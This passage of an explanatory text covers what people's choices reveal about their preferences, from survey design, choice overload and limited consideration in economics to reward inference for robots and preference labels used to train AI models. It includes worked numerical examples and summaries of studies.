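Most of the survey evidence agrees with this. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, found that the number of options affected how consistently people chose but had no systematic effect on what they would pay. Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015), in *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, similarly found that allowing the noise to vary with the design barely changed their estimates of willingness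 to pay. But Chung and colleagues found that the number of options could affect these estimates.

Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, asked residents of New South Wales about restoring a wetland. Each person saw one, two or three restoration plans alongside the current situation. The estimated taste weights differed significantly between the three groups, but the amounts people would pay did not.

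Weng and colleagues also point out that people may answer strategically when a survey could influence public policy. With one plan and the status quo, a person's best strategy is to pick the one she prefers. With several plans, she may pick her second choice if she expects few others to support her favourite. This would change her answer even if her tastes and precision stayed the same.

### Riskier, more extreme and more familiar options

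Large sets can also appear to make people take more risks. Noguchi and Hills (2014) tested this in *Context effects and risk amplification* with 131 people online and 101 students in a laboratory. Each person chose from sets of either two or 32 gambles. Half the gambles in each set were safe, with at least an 80% chance of a small payoff, and half were risky, with at most a 20% chance of a larger one. Some participants could read the odds, while others had to learn them by sampling one random payoff at a time.

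When the payoffs were gains, participants who sampled the gambles chose risky ones significantly more often from a set of 32 than from a set of two. The number of gambles had no significant effect on participants who read the odds instead, or on choices when the payoffs were losses.

The mix of payoffs is enough to produce this result. Suppose every safe gamble pays $0.90 for certain, every risky one has a 10% chance of paying $9, and a person samples each gamble once. With one gamble of each kind, she has a 10% chance of seeing $9. With 16 of each, she has an 81% chance of seeing $9 from at least one risky gamble, which will then look like the best in the set. In simulations by Noguchi and Hills, three different decision rules all led to more risky choices from large sets. A learner who observed these choices might conclude that large sets make people like risk more, even though the difference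 came from the payoffs they happened to see.

The participants weren't choosing carelessly either. Judged by the payoffs they had seen, the gambles they chose from the large sets ranked above roughly 85% to 90% of the others they had sampled.

The contents of the set also matter when people choose between basic and top-of-the-range products. People usually prefer options in the middle of a range, but *Seemingly More Extreme* reports that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets across nine studies with 9,671 participants. A larger set is more likely to contain several options near each end of the range, which makes each one seem less extreme. For example, a €300 hotel looks extreme beside hotels at €80 and €150, but less so if the page also lists hotels at €280 and €320. Changing which options the large set contained could weaken the effect, so the number of options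 was not the only cause.

*When Consumers Go to Extremes*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes three studies by John Gourville and Dilip Soman. They found that adding options can reverse the usual preference for middle options, depending on whether the options are *aligned*. Aligned options offer different amounts of the same features, such as processor speed. Gourville warns that a seller who adds products to the middle of a range may push customers towards its ends.

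People also choose familiar items more often when the set is larger, possibly because unfamiliar items take more effort to evaluate. *Choice or information overload?* (Le Lec, Lumeau and Tarroux, 2016) proposes a model in which people favour familiar goods because they are unsure what the others are worth. It also describes an experiment designed to separate the number of options from the amount of information that comes with them.

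The separation matters because a shift towards familiar items can also arise from the mix of items on offer. Suppose a shopper picks the jam she expects to like most. She knows how much she likes each familiar jam and assumes that every unfamiliar one is average. With one familiar and one unfamiliar jam, she picks the familiar one half the time. With ten of each, she picks an unfamiliar jam only if all ten familiar ones are below average, which happens about once in 1,000 times. She follows the same rule in both cases, and neither set overwhelms her.

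### Choice overload

*Choice overload* refers to several ways extra options might make people worse off. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, in which a supermarket table displayed either six or 24 jams. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, report that 12% of customers bought a jam when there were six and only 2% when there were 24. People usually quote figures of 30% and 3%, which include only the customers who stopped at the table. That comparison is harder to interpret because the size of the display may have affected who stopped.

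If tastes stay the same, a random utility model cannot explain this result. Adding jams gives people more chances to find one they prefer to buying nothing, so the share who buy nothing should not rise.

Later results have been mixed, and some direct replications have failed. A 2010 meta-analysis of 63 experiments, by Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues, found an average effect near zero but a lot of variation between experiments. A 2015 meta-analysis of 99 experiments, by Alexander Chernev and colleagues, concluded that overload is more likely when the decision is difficult (for instance, because time is short), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure what they want, or when they have no firm intention of buying. These findings are compatible, since an average near zero can include some experiments with overload and others in which people benefited from more options.

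Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* describes a study of over 7,000 people in six countries, who felt they had too little choice more often than too much. Having too little also hurt their satisfaction more. In six studies with 3,549 participants, *Choice Set Size Shapes Self-Expression* found that people considered their choices more self-expressive when they chose from larger sets, whether or not those sets suited their tastes better.

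Dean and colleagues argue that researchers have probably underestimated overload because the usual test is too weak. It detects overload only if people choose the *default*, such as buying nothing, more often from the large set than from the small one. But without overload, they should choose the default much less often from the large set. For example, if 12% of customers buy when there are six jams, and each jam appeals to customers independently, about 40% should buy when there are 24. If only 15% did, the extra jams would have put off more than half of the expected buyers, but the usual test would find no overload because 15% is more than 12%.

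The test can be made stricter without assuming that tastes for different options are independent. Suppose 20% of travellers would book if only one of three hotels were available, whichever one it was, and 40% would book if any two were available. Each hotel must then appeal to a different 20% of travellers, so 60% should book when all three are available. If only 50% do, some travellers who would have booked from a smaller set have booked nothing, even though more travellers book than would with one or two hotels.

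Dean and colleagues tested their approach on 1,832 people recruited online. The default was a sure payment of seven points, worth $3.50, and the alternatives were 12 sums written in words. Only two sums were worth more than the default, at eight and ten points. Each person chose once from the full set and nine times from small random sets containing the default and one or two sums.

| Alternatives to the sure payment | Share who took the sure payment |
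|---|---|
| The eight-point sum | 9.0% |
| The ten-point sum | 10.3% |
| Both of these sums | 11.4% |
| All 12 sums | 22.3% |
| Average across the 78 small sets | 70.7% |

Comparing the full set with the average small set would show no overload, because most small sets contained nothing better than the default. But people took the default more than twice as often from the full set as when the eight-point sum was the only alternative. A researcher who picked one small set at random would have had only a 19% chance of finding that people took the default significantly more often from the full set.

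Comparing the large set with whichever small set has the lowest share creates the opposite risk. The lowest of 78 noisy estimates will be low partly by chance, so a test that ignores this could find overload where there is none. After correcting for this, Dean and colleagues still found five small sets from which people took the default significantly less often than from the large set. Their results also suggest that overload had already begun with three options, including the default.

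The evidence for overload in this experiment is strong, but the default was unusually tempting. It was a plain number at the top of the screen, already selected, and worth more than most of the sums. Someone who took it from the full set gave up at most $1.50 and avoided a lot of arithmetic. Dean and colleagues also applied their tests to data from another team's experiment, in which people chose from sets of up to six lotteries and the default was obviously worse than the alternatives. They found no overload there.

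Survey results also conflict on whether people choose the status quo more often when they have more alternatives. *The Dimensionality of a Choice Experiment* cites a 2009 study by Kevin Boyle and Semra Özdemir in which people chose it more often with three alternatives than with two. In *Uncovering context-induced status quo effects in choice experiments*, Oehlmann, Meyerhoff and colleagues found that people chose it less often as the number of alternatives rose. By Dean and colleagues' argument, such a fall doesn't rule out overload, because it may be smaller than it would be without overload.

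### Assuming one noise level

A learner that assumes the same precision for every set will misinterpret choices from large sets. When Caplin and colleagues fitted a model with random errors to the short sums in their first experiment, the standard deviation of the error was $1.90 for sets of ten and $3.57 for sets of 40. A learner that measured the noise in the smaller sets and applied it to the larger ones would mistake the extra noise for weaker preferences, estimating a true difference of $4 between two options as about $2.13. The earlier calculations of how much a choice reveals also held precision fixed. If precision falls as options are added, the most informative set is smaller than calculated.

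This error is easy to make because choices reveal only the product of precision and utility. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, give examples of published papers that misinterpret their estimates for this reason. A wrong assumption about noise can also lead researchers to find effects that don't exist. *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* makes this point about choices for the present and the future, and finds that choices for the future may be noisier.

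The sure payment in the overload experiment shows how large the mistake can be. If a learner fits the logit rule to choices from the 12 sets that paired the sure payment with a single sum, it will predict that 4.9% of people take the sure payment when all 12 sums are available. In the experiment, 22.3% did. To fit the choices from the full set while keeping its noise level and the utilities of the sums fixed, the learner has to raise the utility of the sure payment by 1.7 units. It would then infer that people like the sure payment far more than their other choices suggest.

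Part of the gap arises because people differ, and some take the sure payment almost regardless of the alternatives. But Dean and colleagues estimate that even a random utility model allowing any mix of stable tastes could explain a share of at most 9.8%.

A learner can reduce these errors by estimating a separate precision for each set size, if its data include choices among similar options from sets of different sizes. This doesn't solve the problem if people never looked at some options. Caplin and colleagues fitted a separate noise level to each type of set in their second experiment. When students chose among 40 long sums, the model predicted that they would miss the best option 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

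## What can be learned if the options considered are unknown?

Purchases alone can't show whether people rejected an option or never considered it. A learner who doesn't know which options people considered can often narrow people's preferences down to a range. Narrowing them further requires repeated choices by the same people, or events that changed what people noticed but not what they liked. The problem is harder for machines that learn from human behaviour, because they have to guess everything a person could have done.

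### One set of bookings, many explanations

Suppose a town has only two hotels, the Harbour and the Market, and 73% of travellers book the Harbour. If everyone compared the two, the logit rule with b = 1 implies that the Harbour's utility is higher by about 1. But it might be that travellers find the hotels equally good and 46% of them never notice the Market. The other 54% would split evenly, so the Harbour would get 46% + 27% = 73%.

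If nobody considers only the Market, the Harbour's share is

h + (1 − h)·p

where h is the share of travellers who consider only the Harbour, and p is the chance that someone who considers both books the Harbour. The learner knows the total but neither h nor p.

| Consider only the Harbour | Book the Harbour if they consider both | Implied lead of the Harbour in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.0 |
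| 30% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 46% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 32.5% | −0.7 |
| 73% | 0% | The Market always wins |

Every row produces the same bookings, so even a million more bookings wouldn't help the learner tell which row is correct. But if the site made sure that everyone saw both hotels, the Harbour's share could stay at 73%, fall to 50% or fall to zero, depending on which row is correct.

The problem also arises with more than two options. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) notes that attention alone can explain any pattern of choices. The learner only has to suppose that each person considered a single option and that the share who considered each option equals the share who chose it.

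Responses to prices can reveal limited attention, but they can't rule it out. Suppose everyone considers both hotels and tastes don't depend on income. Then a tiny rise in the Harbour's price shifts as many bookings to the Market as the same rise in the Market's price shifts to the Harbour. If the responses differ, prices may be affecting what people consider. But *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows that equal responses don't prove that everyone considers both hotels, because responses are also equal when some people consider only one, as long as prices don't change which hotels people consider. If 46% of travellers consider only the Harbour whatever it costs, only the other 54% respond to prices, and their responses to the two price rises are equal.

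### Bounds from a minimum number of options

Researchers can assume very little about attention and accept a less precise answer. Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each person considered at least m of the N available options, where m is two or more. Each person therefore prefers her choice to at least m − 1 other options, so it is among her N − m + 1 favourites.

With three hotels and m = 2, a traveller's booking is her first or second choice. If 40% of travellers book the Airport, at most 60% can rank it last. More generally, for any group of hotels, the share of travellers who book from the group can't exceed the share who have at least one of its hotels among their N − m + 1 favourites. The learner keeps every description of travellers' tastes that satisfies all these conditions. Economists call this *partial identification*. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari,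 2020) describes its aim as finding the whole set of values that could have produced the data, then showing how each extra assumption shrinks that set.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to 111,890 households that bought collision cover from a US car insurer. Each household chose a *deductible* of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000, which is the amount the household itself would pay after an accident. The researchers assumed that each household had considered at least three of these options. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 means an average loss of $100, and they estimated how much more than $100 a household with average risk aversion would pay to avoid that risk.

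| Assumption about what households considered | Extra amount they would pay |
|---|---|
| At least three deductibles, with no other restriction | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, with all sets of the same size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| At least three, with each deductible having its own chance of being considered | $211 to $216 |

The stricter assumptions give much narrower ranges, but those ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. The data are inconsistent with the assumption that all sets of options of the same size are equally likely. Economists had worried that earlier studies, which usually assumed that households considered every option, found implausibly high risk aversion. The wide range obtained without the stricter assumptions shows that much lower risk aversion could explain the households' choices, though it doesn't show that their risk aversion is low.

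The data also contain a strong sign of limited consideration. Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 lowered a household's premium by the same amount as raising it from $200 to $250. A household that accepts $100 of extra risk for that saving should accept another $50 of risk for the same saving, so $200 is almost never the best deductible. Yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. A logit model in which everyone considers all five deductibles can't produce this pattern, but the pattern is easy to explain if many households never considered one of the neighbouring options.

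The researchers estimated that at least 76% of households considered fewer than five deductibles. This estimate depends on their model of how households weigh risks and on the added assumption that the number of deductibles a household considers is unrelated to its risk aversion. Some households may instead have considered every deductible and made a mistake. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of half the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, they could no longer rule out from the data that every household was indifferent to risk.

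The method is most useful when people consider a large share of the options. If a traveller considered at least three of Lisbon's 1,400 places to stay, the learner can conclude only that she prefers the one she booked to at least two others.

### Several choices by the same person

Repeated choices can separate taste from attention. Suppose each traveller makes three visits to the town with two hotels and considers the same hotels each time. The explanations that fit a single booking equally well then predict different patterns across the three bookings.

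| Explanation | Harbour all three times | Some of each | Market all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone considers both, and 73% of bookings go to the Harbour | 38.9% | 59.1% | 2.0% |
| The hotels are equally good, but 46% consider only the Harbour | 52.7% | 40.5% | 6.8% |
| Everyone who considers the Market prefers it, but 73% consider only the Harbour | 73% | 0% | 27% |

If a hotel gets its bookings from a few people who return every time, probably few people consider it, but the ones who consider it like it. If many people book it occasionally, it is probably well known, but people don't especially like it.

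*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) gives a general method for recovering the sets of options people consider and how often they choose each option from each set, using at least three observed choices per person. The method doesn't require a formula for utility, and it allows people with different tastes to consider different sets. It assumes that a person's set stays the same across her choices, that she has some chance of choosing each option in it, and that her choices are otherwise independent of one another.

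Their result also limits how many different consideration sets the population can have. With three choices per person, there can be no more sets than options. If some travellers consider only the Harbour, some only the Market and some both, there are three sets for two hotels, so the condition fails with three choices per person, but it holds with five. To allow every possible set, researchers need at most 2N + 1 choices per person, where N is the number of options. That is at most 11 purchases per person for five brands of cereal and 2,801 bookings per person for 1,400 hotels.

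Three choices can be enough if the sets of options have a simple structure, such as when each set contains the one before it. For example, a cyclist can reach every restaurant that a pedestrian can, and a driver can reach all of those and more.

Habit is a more serious problem. A traveller who returns to the Harbour because she stayed there last time looks like someone who has never heard of the Market. Aguiar and Kashaev extend their method to let each choice depend on the previous one, but this requires at least five choices per person.

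They tested the basic method on 47,509 US households that bought breakfast cereal on three consecutive shopping trips, usually about a week apart. They grouped the cereals into five brands: General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker, store brands and all others. About 40% of households considered all five, and about 16% considered only one. Roughly 58% considered Quaker, compared with about 80% for each of the other brands.

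Accounting for these differences changed the estimated response to prices. In the largest market, a model in which everyone considers every brand implied that a 1% price rise would reduce Quaker's share by 2.4%. When consideration sets could differ between households, the estimate was 0.7%. For General Mills, the estimate fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. The estimated effect of price on utility was also about ten times as strong for households that considered everything except Quaker as for those that considered all five brands.

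These numbers make the exact sets look more certain than they are. The 47,509 households were spread across 34 markets, an average of about 1,400 per market. In simulations with 2,000 people and five consideration sets, the method found all five sets in 64% of runs when the sets had a simple structure, and in 29% when they varied more in size. On average, it found more than four of the five. With 50,000 people, it found all five in over 90% of runs.

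### Events that change attention

A learner can also look for something that changes what people consider but not what they like. Suppose the booking site shows a random group of travellers a banner that makes all of them consider both hotels. If 73% of this group book the Harbour, travellers were already considering both. If only 50% do, they like the hotels equally, and the Harbour leads among other travellers because more of them consider it.

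Advertising can help separate which products buyers know about from which they like. Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, studied a market in which the 15 largest firms introduced about 200 products a year, so buyers were unlikely to know them all. In her model, advertising can affect which computers a buyer knows about but not how much the buyer likes them. She estimated a median markup of about 19% in 1998, compared with 5% in models that assume buyers know every computer. Buyers who know of fewer alternatives are less likely to switch when a price rises, so firms can charge more.

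Goeree had no data linking individual buyers' purchases to the advertisements they saw, so she combined sales figures with a survey of people's media habits and computer purchases. Her estimates also depend on the assumption that advertising informs people without persuading them. If the banner for the Market shows a beautiful roof terrace, travellers who see it may like the hotel more, and the learner will wrongly attribute some of the resulting bookings to the banner making travellers notice the hotel.

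Some events force people to pay attention. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) lists several that economists have used. Households choose an electricity company when they move, people on Medicare have to pick a new drug plan when theirs disappears, and subscribers have to decide whether to renew when their credit card expires.

Suppose 95% of subscribers normally renew, but only 60% of those whose card has expired do. If both groups have the same tastes and an expired card makes people fully attentive, 60% of subscribers want the service. For 95% of the normal group to renew, 87.5% must renew without thinking about it, because 87.5% + 12.5% × 0.6 = 95%. The 87.5% estimate will be too high if some people want the service but don't bother to enter a new card number.

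The learner can also look for something that changes preferences but not attention. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) describes how this works with two options. If conditions vary enough that almost everyone prefers one option at one extreme and the other option at the opposite extreme, the share still choosing the less preferred option at each extreme reveals how many people consider only that option. For example, if the Harbour's price keeps rising and its share levels off at 46%, then 46% of travellers consider only the Harbour. The method fails if people use price to decide which hotels to look at.

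Collecting data on what people considered is often simpler. Barseghyan and colleagues cite studies that used web-browsing records for online book purchases and surveys of price quotes for car insurance. These records can miss options that people knew about from elsewhere.

### Behaviour as a choice

Developers of robots and other AI systems often want a machine to infer what a person wants from what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by searching for a *reward function* that would explain the person's behaviour. A reward function gives each possible behaviour a score, which plays the same role as utility.

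In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed *reward-rational implicit choice*, a framework that treats many kinds of human feedback as choices. The choice set contains everything the person could have done, and a *grounding function* translates each option into robot behaviour so that the learner can calculate its reward. The learner applies the logit rule to these rewards and uses Bayes's rule to update its beliefs about the reward function.

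| What the person does | Choice set |
|---|---|
| Says which of two routes is better | The two routes |
| Watches a robot and presses the stop button | Stopping it or letting it continue |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Every state they could have reached in the time available |
| Demonstrates a route | Every route they could have demonstrated |

The grounding function matters most when the feedback is not itself a behaviour. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which uses the framework, treats pressing the stop button as choosing a route on which the robot stays where it stopped for the remaining time. Someone who presses it therefore probably prefers that route to what the robot was about to do.

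A comparison or a stop button comes with a known choice set, but the learner has to assume one for a demonstration, and that set can be enormous. A robot that can move in eight directions on a grid has about 4 × 10³¹ possible sequences of 35 moves. The person giving the demonstration has considered almost none of these and may be unable to perform many of them.

### When the assumed choice set is wrong

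*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot assumes the wrong choice set. In its opening example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

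The researchers classify such errors by whether the robot leaves out options the person had, adds options she didn't have, or does both. They also classify them by whether she could have chosen the best option in the two sets combined. They exclude cases where she does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot could then recognise its mistake and switch to a safe default.

Each type of error was tested in four simulated worlds, all 20-by-20 grids with lava on some squares. A robot starts in one corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It knows how much reaching the goal is worth, but has to learn how bad lava is and whether each extra step is good or bad.

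In each test, a simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set. The robot inferred her reward function twice, once assuming her real choice set and once assuming a wrong one, and planned a route from each inference. *Regret* is how much reward the robot lost, under her true reward function, by assuming the wrong set. It can be negative because a wrong set sometimes leads to a better route by luck. There were 24 tests of each type.

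| Class | Robot's error | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to the robot's route. B3's average is high because of a few very bad results, the worst with a regret of 24.7. With only 24 tests, the standard error of that average is about 1.3, so the evidence that B3 can lead to very high regret is much stronger than the evidence for its exact average.

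A fifth world tested a more realistic error. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed that she had also considered routes that ended elsewhere, including one that avoided the lava. Her demonstration was long and crossed some lava, so the robot concluded that she had rejected the lava-free route. Its only mistake was about which routes she had considered, but its regret was 0.666.

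### Errors that cancel and errors that reverse

The average regrets for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign. Suppose the person would demonstrate the same route from either of two choice sets, X and Y. If her real set is X and the robot assumes Y, its regret is the reward it would have earned by assuming X minus the reward it earns by assuming Y. If her real set is Y and the robot assumes X, the two terms are swapped. When both cases are equally likely, the average regret across them is zero.

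Freedman and colleagues prove this for any collection of choice sets that meets these two conditions. The result is less reassuring for a real robot, because its errors are unlikely to be balanced. If its designers always assume that people can do anything, the robot will only ever add options, never omit them, so its errors won't cancel out.

In class B3, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person has only two routes, both bad, and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set includes this route and several shorter ones with less lava, but leaves out the route she rejected. Her route is therefore the longest in the robot's set and has the most lava. The robot infers that she likes lava and long routes, when she dislikes both.

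The same thing could happen with hotels. Suppose a traveller finds only two vacancies, both on noisy streets, and books the quieter one. A learner that doesn't know about the noisier one, and compares her booking with three quiet hotels that were full, will conclude that she likes noise.

If the robot's set includes everything the person considered, as in B2, her choice can't be the worst option in it, provided she considered at least two options with different rewards. The shopper with the peanuts considered only one option, which is why the robot got her preferences completely backwards. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should therefore assume a large choice set, because a large set makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely.

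### The case for assuming fewer options

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The arm is so hard to control that she can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes that she could have spilled any amount, it infers that she wants to spill coffee, because she spilled more than in most of the alternatives.

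They analyse a person who always picks the best option in her choice set. If her demonstration is the best of everything she could do, it is also the best in any smaller set that contains it. A robot that assumes too few options will therefore never rule out her true reward function. At worst, it assumes that she had no alternative, so every reward function explains the demonstration equally well and the robot learns nothing. If the robot assumes too many options, one of them may be better than her demonstration. The robot will then rule out her true reward function, and may become certain of a wrong one.

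The robot can't rely on demonstrations to show the limits of what people can do, because people who are trying to teach it avoid their worst options. Suppose someone can either tilt the cup, for a reward of 1, or turn it over, for a reward of 0, and chooses with a precision of 5. The chance that the robot sees her turn the cup over at least once in 50 demonstrations is only 29%.

Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives by modifying the demonstration. They add small errors, reduce the number of joystick commands or hold the commands more constant. Most of these versions spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

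They tested the method with ten students, who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. The method estimated the students' goals more accurately than one based on the assumption that they could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred the results. But the researchers designed every task so that students couldn't fully demonstrate what they wanted, which favours a method that allows for such limits. The robot might correct a skilled user who tilts a cup on purpose, perhaps to pour from it.

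The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the size of the set matters less than which options the robot wrongly includes or leaves out. In B3, the robot adds better options that the person didn't have and leaves out worse ones that she did have. Jonnavittula and Losey's method instead leaves out better options that she may have been unable to produce and adds worse ones that she probably could have produced.

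The papers also disagree about how the size of the set affects the robot's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, without noise, too large a set makes a robot overconfident, and they find the same in simulations with noisy choices. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, robots that added options tended to be underconfident. A learner that allows for noise can err in either direction. Suppose a learner thinks a traveller is equally likely to want quiet or nightlife. The Harbour scores 1 for quiet and 0 for nightlife, and the Market scores 0 and 1. If she books the Harbour and b is 1, the probability that she wants quiet rises to 73%. If the learner wrongly adds a hotel that scores 2 for quiet and 0 for nightlife, it rises to only 54%, because someone who wanted quiet would probably have booked that hotel.

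### Learning when several explanations fit

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a person's behaviour alone is generally not enough to infer both her reward function and how she chooses. In the town with two hotels, for example, a learner can't use bookings alone to separate what travellers like from what they notice. The learner has to assume how people choose or learn it from other data. *Supervised Reward Inference* does the second by training a model to predict reward functions directly from behaviour, including behaviour that is far from optimal. The model can correct for people's limitations without a list of their options, but its corrections may be wrong for people whose limitations differ from those in the training data.

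A learner can also keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the one that limits the damage if it is wrong. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) takes this approach, which resembles the economists' bounds. Suppose the learner knows that at most 60% of travellers consider only the Harbour and that nobody considers only the Market. The Harbour's lead in utility is therefore between −0.73 and 1.00. A learner who picks the middle of that range, about 0.13, can be wrong by at most 0.86. A learner who assumes that everyone considered both hotels would estimate 1.00 and could be wrong by 1.73.

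## What does a choice between two AI responses reveal?

A choice between two AI responses reveals which one a person prefers as an answer to one prompt, which is at most one bit of information. It doesn't reveal whether either response is good. How much a developer learns also depends on how the responses differ. Both usually come from the model in training, so people mostly compare the kinds of responses that model already tends to write.

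### One label

Suppose someone asks an AI model how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The model writes two responses, one recommending cold water and the other bleach, and an annotator prefers the first. Developers call this judgment a *label*. The choice set contains only these two responses from a candidate pool of everything the model could have written. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses that are 200 fragments long.

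Anthropic-HH, a public dataset that researchers often use to study RLHF, has 160,800 labelled pairs in its training portion. At one bit per label, the most a choice between two responses can provide, the labels would contain about 20 kilobytes of information. Noise reduces this amount. If one response has a reward 1 higher than the other, and either is equally likely to be the higher one, a label provides 0.16 bits, the same as in the example with two hotels.

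A reward model can score responses that nobody has labelled because it starts as a language model that has learned which texts resemble one another. Developers add a layer that converts its internal representation of a response into a single number, then adjust the model to fit the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes this fitting as logistic regression on differences in reward. The book warns that the labels don't determine the reward of responses unlike those in the data.

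### The missing level

As with the hotels' utilities, adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the labels, and the constant can be different for every prompt. Suppose the two carpet responses have rewards of 3 and 2, and two responses to a medical question have rewards of −5 and −6. Annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from the labels whether a prompt's two responses are both excellent or both dangerous.

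This doesn't matter for every purpose. RLHF aims for a model that gives response y the probability

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, π₀ is the model before this training, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constant added to every reward for x cancels here too. Developers therefore don't need the absolute level to make the better responses to a prompt more likely. They need it to decide whether any response is good enough to show.

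Labels also lack the information needed to make trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove this with two models that differ on only two prompts. Model A is better on the first and model B on the second. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Because they agree on the responses, they produce identical labels, so any method that uses only those labels will pick the wrong model for one of the developers.

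If annotators' choices are noisy, how often they choose one response over another can reveal how strongly they prefer it. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that annotators might reject a response with a spelling mistake almost as often as one with dangerous medical advice, and that datasets usually contain only one label per pair. They instead asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. The annotators reported that giving an amount took about 6–10% longer than giving an ordinary label.

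The researchers used the data to compare two forms of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. One form used ordinary labels, and the other used the amounts annotators would pay. On new pairs, the two models did about equally well. The model trained on ordinary labels favoured the preferred response 51.1% of the time, and the model trained on the amounts did so 51.6% of the time. When the researchers weighted each pair by the amount annotators would pay, the scores were 52.8% and 56.7%. The model trained on ordinary labels did better when the responses differed only in style. Training on the amounts therefore seems to have improved the model on the more important differences without making it right more often overall.

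### Ties

If annotators have to pick the better of two responses, the label doesn't record whether they saw much difference. In MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair, *PLC-DPO* (2026) counts 4,413 pairs with unanimous preferences, 4,774 with divided opinions and 1,274 that most annotators called a tie. A dataset that records only the preferred response for each pair loses these distinctions.

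A tie suggests that the difference in reward is small. In one standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, if equally good responses tie a third of the time, responses whose rewards differ by 3 units tie only 7% of the time. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits from including ties when training on preferences, but had no data with ties recorded by human annotators.

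Ties are harder to interpret when researchers use them to compare models rather than responses. In arena-style tests, where users vote between responses from two models, 30–40% of votes are ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties are more common for very easy or highly objective questions, and that ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved predictions by 1–3%. If two models both name the capital of France correctly, the tie is little evidence that they are equally capable.

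A tie also doesn't reveal whether both responses are good or both are bad. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for AI-generated video, uses ties only when both videos are good and trains the model to give them similar scores. It argues that treating pairs of bad videos as ties would make the model worse at distinguishing between outputs.

### Rejecting both responses

An annotator who can reject both responses has an outside option, which gives rewards a fixed zero point. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on such choices using the logit rule. The reward of a response is then

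R(y) = ln(chance of choosing y / chance of rejecting both)

If annotators choose the first carpet response 50% of the time, the second 20%, and neither 30%, the rewards are 0.51 and −0.41. The first response is above the annotators' standard for that prompt, and the second is below it.

Rho and Lee tested the method with a small language model that continued film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to simulate annotators who wanted positive reviews. The system generated one or more responses to each of 1,000 prompts and accepted the highest-scoring one if its estimated reward was above zero. It accepted 104 bad responses when it generated one response per prompt and 210 when it generated 32, because more responses gave the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one.

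They reduced this number to 63 by checking after 16 responses and again after 32, with a higher threshold the second time. The average quality of the best responses fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the simulated annotators followed exactly the choice rule that the reward model assumed, so results with real people would probably be worse.

Real people's standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models and can vote that "both are bad". They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only comparisons between models whose versions stayed fixed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Among votes that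 picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend during 2024.

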